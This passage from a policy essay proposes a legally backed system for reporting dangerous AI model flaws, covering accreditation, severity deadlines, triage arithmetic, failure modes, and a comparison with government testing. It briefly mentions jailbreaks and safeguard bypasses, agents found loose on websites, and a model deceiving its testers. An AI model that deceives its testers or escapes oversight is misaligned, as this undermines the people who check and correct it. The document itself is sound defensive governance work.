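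Researchers have built part of the intake, a reporting tool called FLARE-AI that can prepare one report for many recipients, sparing a researcher what could be a day or more of filling in forms. At its launch in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). But FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require.

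There is still no government office that receives, tests and passes on reports about dangerous models. CNAS asked for one in June 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, were still pressing the administration in October for federal safety standards and independent testing.

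### A concrete design

A better channel would need legal backing, because a developer can narrow or close a voluntary one. The numbers suggested here are starting points, and a regulator should revise them after the first year.

A public accreditor would approve organisations field by field, beginning with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and child sexual abuse material. Applicants would show their skill by finding flaws that the accreditor had planted in a test model, which is better evidence of skill than a record of notices that companies accepted. An accredited organisation could not develop competing models, take money from a developer it reports on, or have the power to issue orders. Its status would expire after three years unless it reapplied. Everyone else could use the same form, but their reports would not get priority.

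Each report would go to the developer and the regulator at the same time, and the response deadline would run from an automatic receipt with a reference number. The report's summary would state the model, the type of danger and how often the behaviour occurred. The method and any harmful output would go into a sealed annex, which only the developer's response team and the independent testers could open. If other companies' models might share the flaw, the regulator would warn those companies too. Confidentiality agreements would have to permit this, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

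The independent testers, who could come from Britain's AI Security Institute or from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, would try to reproduce the behaviour, then run the same tasks on other widely available models. They would grade the finding on a published scale that links each grade to an action. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a scheme from software security that sorts flaws into categories such as "track", "attend" and "act", because people can't tell from a numerical score what to do next.

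All the deadlines in the table run from the automatic receipt.

| Severity | Typical finding | A person replies | Testers finish | Developer acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Working help with an attack that could kill many people | 1 hour | 1 day | 2 days |
| High | Expert help with serious attacks that other tools do not give | 4 hours | 3 days | 10 days |
| Medium | A limited gain over existing tools | 2 days | 14 days | 60 days |
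| Low | No gain over existing tools | 7 days | 30 days | Reasoned answer only |

The reporter would suggest a grade, and the testers could change it once they had looked at the evidence. One day is a short but plausible time to confirm a jailbreak that comes with a working method. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from scratch within six hours. Biological findings would take longer to confirm, so the first grade would have to rely on expert judgement.

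"Acts" means putting some protection in place, such as blocking the technique or limiting a risky feature to users who have verified their identity. A lasting repair could follow. Fable 5 took 19 days to return with a new classifier, so a two-day limit for a complete repair would often be unrealistic.

The developer would see the evidence in writing and could answer it before the grade became final. In a critical case, the developer would put the first protection in place while the argument continued. Either side could appeal to a reviewer from a list that both had accepted before any dispute. A notice could never take a model offline by itself. The regulator would have to order that in a separate decision and explain it with the testers' written findings.

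Within a week, a public register would show the developer, the field and the date of each report, but nothing about the method. The reporter could publish a summary after the repair or after 60 days, whichever came first. The accreditor could extend the 60-day period if the developer was making real progress, and could keep the method secret for as long as publishing it would mainly help attackers. Every three months the regulator would publish how many reports arrived, how serious they were, and how often developers missed a deadline.

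Public money would pay for the testers and the reporters. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted $400,000 per staff member. At that rate, ten accredited organisations with three testers each would cost $12 million a year, on top of the $8 million for a coordinator. Neither sum includes laboratory work or the independent testing team. A levy on large developers could raise the money, provided the accreditor distributed it so that no organisation depended on the company it was testing.

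The accreditor would check a random sample of each organisation's reports every year. It could revoke an organisation's status for careless reports, leaks or undeclared interests. Trusted flaggers are suspended automatically when they are investigated, but here only an investigation into a leak would lead to automatic suspension. This would prevent a developer from silencing a critic just by complaining.

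Reporters would also need legal protection, which new AI laws do not reliably offer. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten US state bills it examined. The law creating the channel should protect both accredited and ordinary reporters if they follow published testing rules.

### A month with 1,000 reports

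Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a month, 20 of them serious, and staff can examine 100. If they chose those 100 at random, they would find two serious ones on average. The table shows what happens if they examine reports from accredited reporters first and use any remaining time on a random selection of the rest. It assumes they recognise every serious report they examine.

| Accredited reports | Serious ones among them | Found in accredited reports | Found in the rest | Total found |
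|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 0.3 | About 15 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | About 3 |
| 300 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If 15 of the 50 accredited reports are serious, staff who read those 50 first find all 15 and have time for 50 of the other 950 reports. Only five of those 950 are serious, so staff find another 0.3 on average. If only two of the accredited reports are serious, reading them first barely helps.

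Priority helps only when accredited reports are more likely than average to be serious. Across all 1,000 reports, 2% are serious. If only one of the 50 accredited reports were serious, which is also 2%, staff would find two serious reports in total, the same as if they read reports in random order. In the last row, 5% of the accredited reports are serious, but there are so many that staff can read only a third of them, so they miss ten of the 15 serious ones.

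A limit on the number of reports would help in that case. If the accredited organisations could send only 100 between them, they would have to choose which to send. Even if they wrongly discarded five of the 15 serious reports, staff would find the other ten, twice as many as without the limit.

Giving accredited reports priority makes staff less likely to read the others. If staff read reports in random order, each has a 10% chance of being read. If they read accredited reports first, the chance for an unaccredited report falls to about 5% when there are 50 accredited reports and to zero when there are 300. With 300, reserving 20 of the 100 places for unaccredited reports would raise that chance to about 3%, but staff would then find four serious accredited reports instead of five. That looks like a bad exchange in any single month, but without the reserved places nobody would learn whether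 the unaccredited reports described dangers that the accredited organisations were missing.

### Eight ways it could fail

Developers might not give accredited reports the promised priority. Some platforms have never decided on trusted flaggers' notices, and flaggers and platforms still disagree about when to start measuring response time. AI developers also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a company's record of a known danger could help people who later sue it for negligence. Sending each report to the regulator as well removes much of this incentive, because the record exists whether or not the developer answers. The regulator should also publish response times for accredited and ordinary reports separately, and fine developers for unexplained silence but not for a reasoned refusal.

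Accreditation without funding would favour organisations that already have money. Sekwenz and colleagues warn that some causes will never get a trusted flagger because nobody has the time and skills. One participant in their study also felt exposed to court cases in which a platform would try to discredit evidence the organisation had gathered for free. Grants should last as long as the accreditation and cover legal defence. If nobody applied in an important field, the accreditor could pay a university or charity to build a team.

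A rival or a government might use the channel for its own purposes. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor when it reported Fable 5, and the dispute over Frontex shows how a request from an official body can feel like a command. Competitors should still be able to report, but their reports should get priority only if an independent tester has confirmed the finding. The role of government testers is harder to decide. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, whereas CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order against Anthropic. Either could check other people's reports, but its own findings should be checked by a different laboratory.

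Too many reports could overwhelm the staff, as they did at curl even after the reports had improved. Legal duties to report can make this worse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies may report too much to avoid liability if the definition of what they must report is unclear, citing similar problems at the US hotline for child sexual abuse material. Each accredited organisation should have a monthly limit on reports, with an exception for critical findings. The accreditor should raise or lower the limit according to how many of the organisation's past reports were serious.

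Someone could steal the dangerous details. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies already fear leaks when they share information. Sending every report to two recipients increases the risk, and the sealed annex reduces it. Testers should also delete harmful output once they have confirmed a finding. For chemical and biological weapons, everyone except a few specialists may need only a description of the type of help the model gave.

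The accreditor might choose experts in the wrong fields. Three of the trusted flagger organisations in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues had registered for more areas of expertise than their websites described. Flaggers also tend to stay strictly within their registered fields, even when somebody brings them a problem from outside. A team accredited for cyberattacks might therefore hesitate to report that a model had begun to deceive its testers. Practical tests would expose exaggerated claims of expertise. An organisation with a finding outside its field should be able to ask an accredited specialist to review and co-sign the report. Every year, the accreditor should compare its list of fields with actual incidents and with the serious reports from the ordinary queue.

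A deadline could push a developer into withdrawing a model unnecessarily. Platforms facing one-sided penalties have an incentive to remove lawful posts, and Anthropic had so little time in June that it could only switch its models off. The design reduces this risk by counting partial protection as action and testing other models first. If those models give attackers the same help, withdrawing one product achieves little. A developer that cannot meet a deadline should be able to submit a plan and continue, as long as the testers agree that the danger is limited in the meantime.

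Open-weight models are the hardest failure case, because nobody can recall them after release. They also gain advanced capabilities fairly quickly. According to *Policy Pulse*, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Defenders who receive a report about a closed model may therefore have less than a year before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities.

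In that case the report should go to people who can protect the targets. In their second scenario, O'Brien and colleagues imagine researchers finding that a new version of a biological design tool helps create dangerous viruses. Government laboratories confirm the result, DNA manufacturers develop better checks on orders, and vaccine researchers use the same tool for defence. Websites that host the model's files could also stop offering them. Transluce already reserves the right to warn such platforms when a flaw may affect other systems, and is especially careful with details about open-weight models. These measures can slow an attacker but would not stop someone who has already downloaded the model.

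### Open reporting or government testing instead?

Critics could reasonably ask why reporters should need accreditation. Hugging Face had no special status when it caught OpenAI's agents, nor did the volunteers who later found stray agents on abandoned websites. A single public form would spare small groups the paperwork, which took one trusted flagger more than 200 hours, and would leave no accreditor for companies or governments to influence. AI may also eliminate the queue. If software agents could try to reproduce every report, they might find all 20 serious ones in the example, and accreditation would add nothing.

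The last point is a good reason to stop prioritising accredited reporters in any field where staff or software can check every report promptly. But software cannot easily check a report with redacted evidence, a biological finding that needs a laboratory, or an incident whose traces are on the victim's computers. For those, the recipient still has to decide whose report to take up first. The proposed channel stays open to everybody, so the choice is whether to order the queue by what is known about the reporter. The example suggests doing so only while accredited reports remain clearly better than the rest.

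There is a stronger case for replacing the channel with government testing. Officials can examine models before release, when a developer can still prevent harm. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring of 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards to help it look for national security risks. An outside reporter using a public model could not test those versions. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that such vetting be mandatory and draw on classified information, which a charity could not see.

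But even very thorough testing misses problems. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within about two days. After release, models also interact with users, tools and other agents that no test fully reproduces.

A government can ignore its own testers, too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. In the same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI's budget this year was about $15 million, while its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. If a government silences or underfunds its testers, outside reporters may be the only independent source of warnings.

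Testing and reporting therefore work better together, because testers can use reports to decide where to look. If governments can fund only one, they should fund the testers. Without anyone to reproduce the findings, regulators would have to choose between the reporter's word and the developer's, as US officials did in June.
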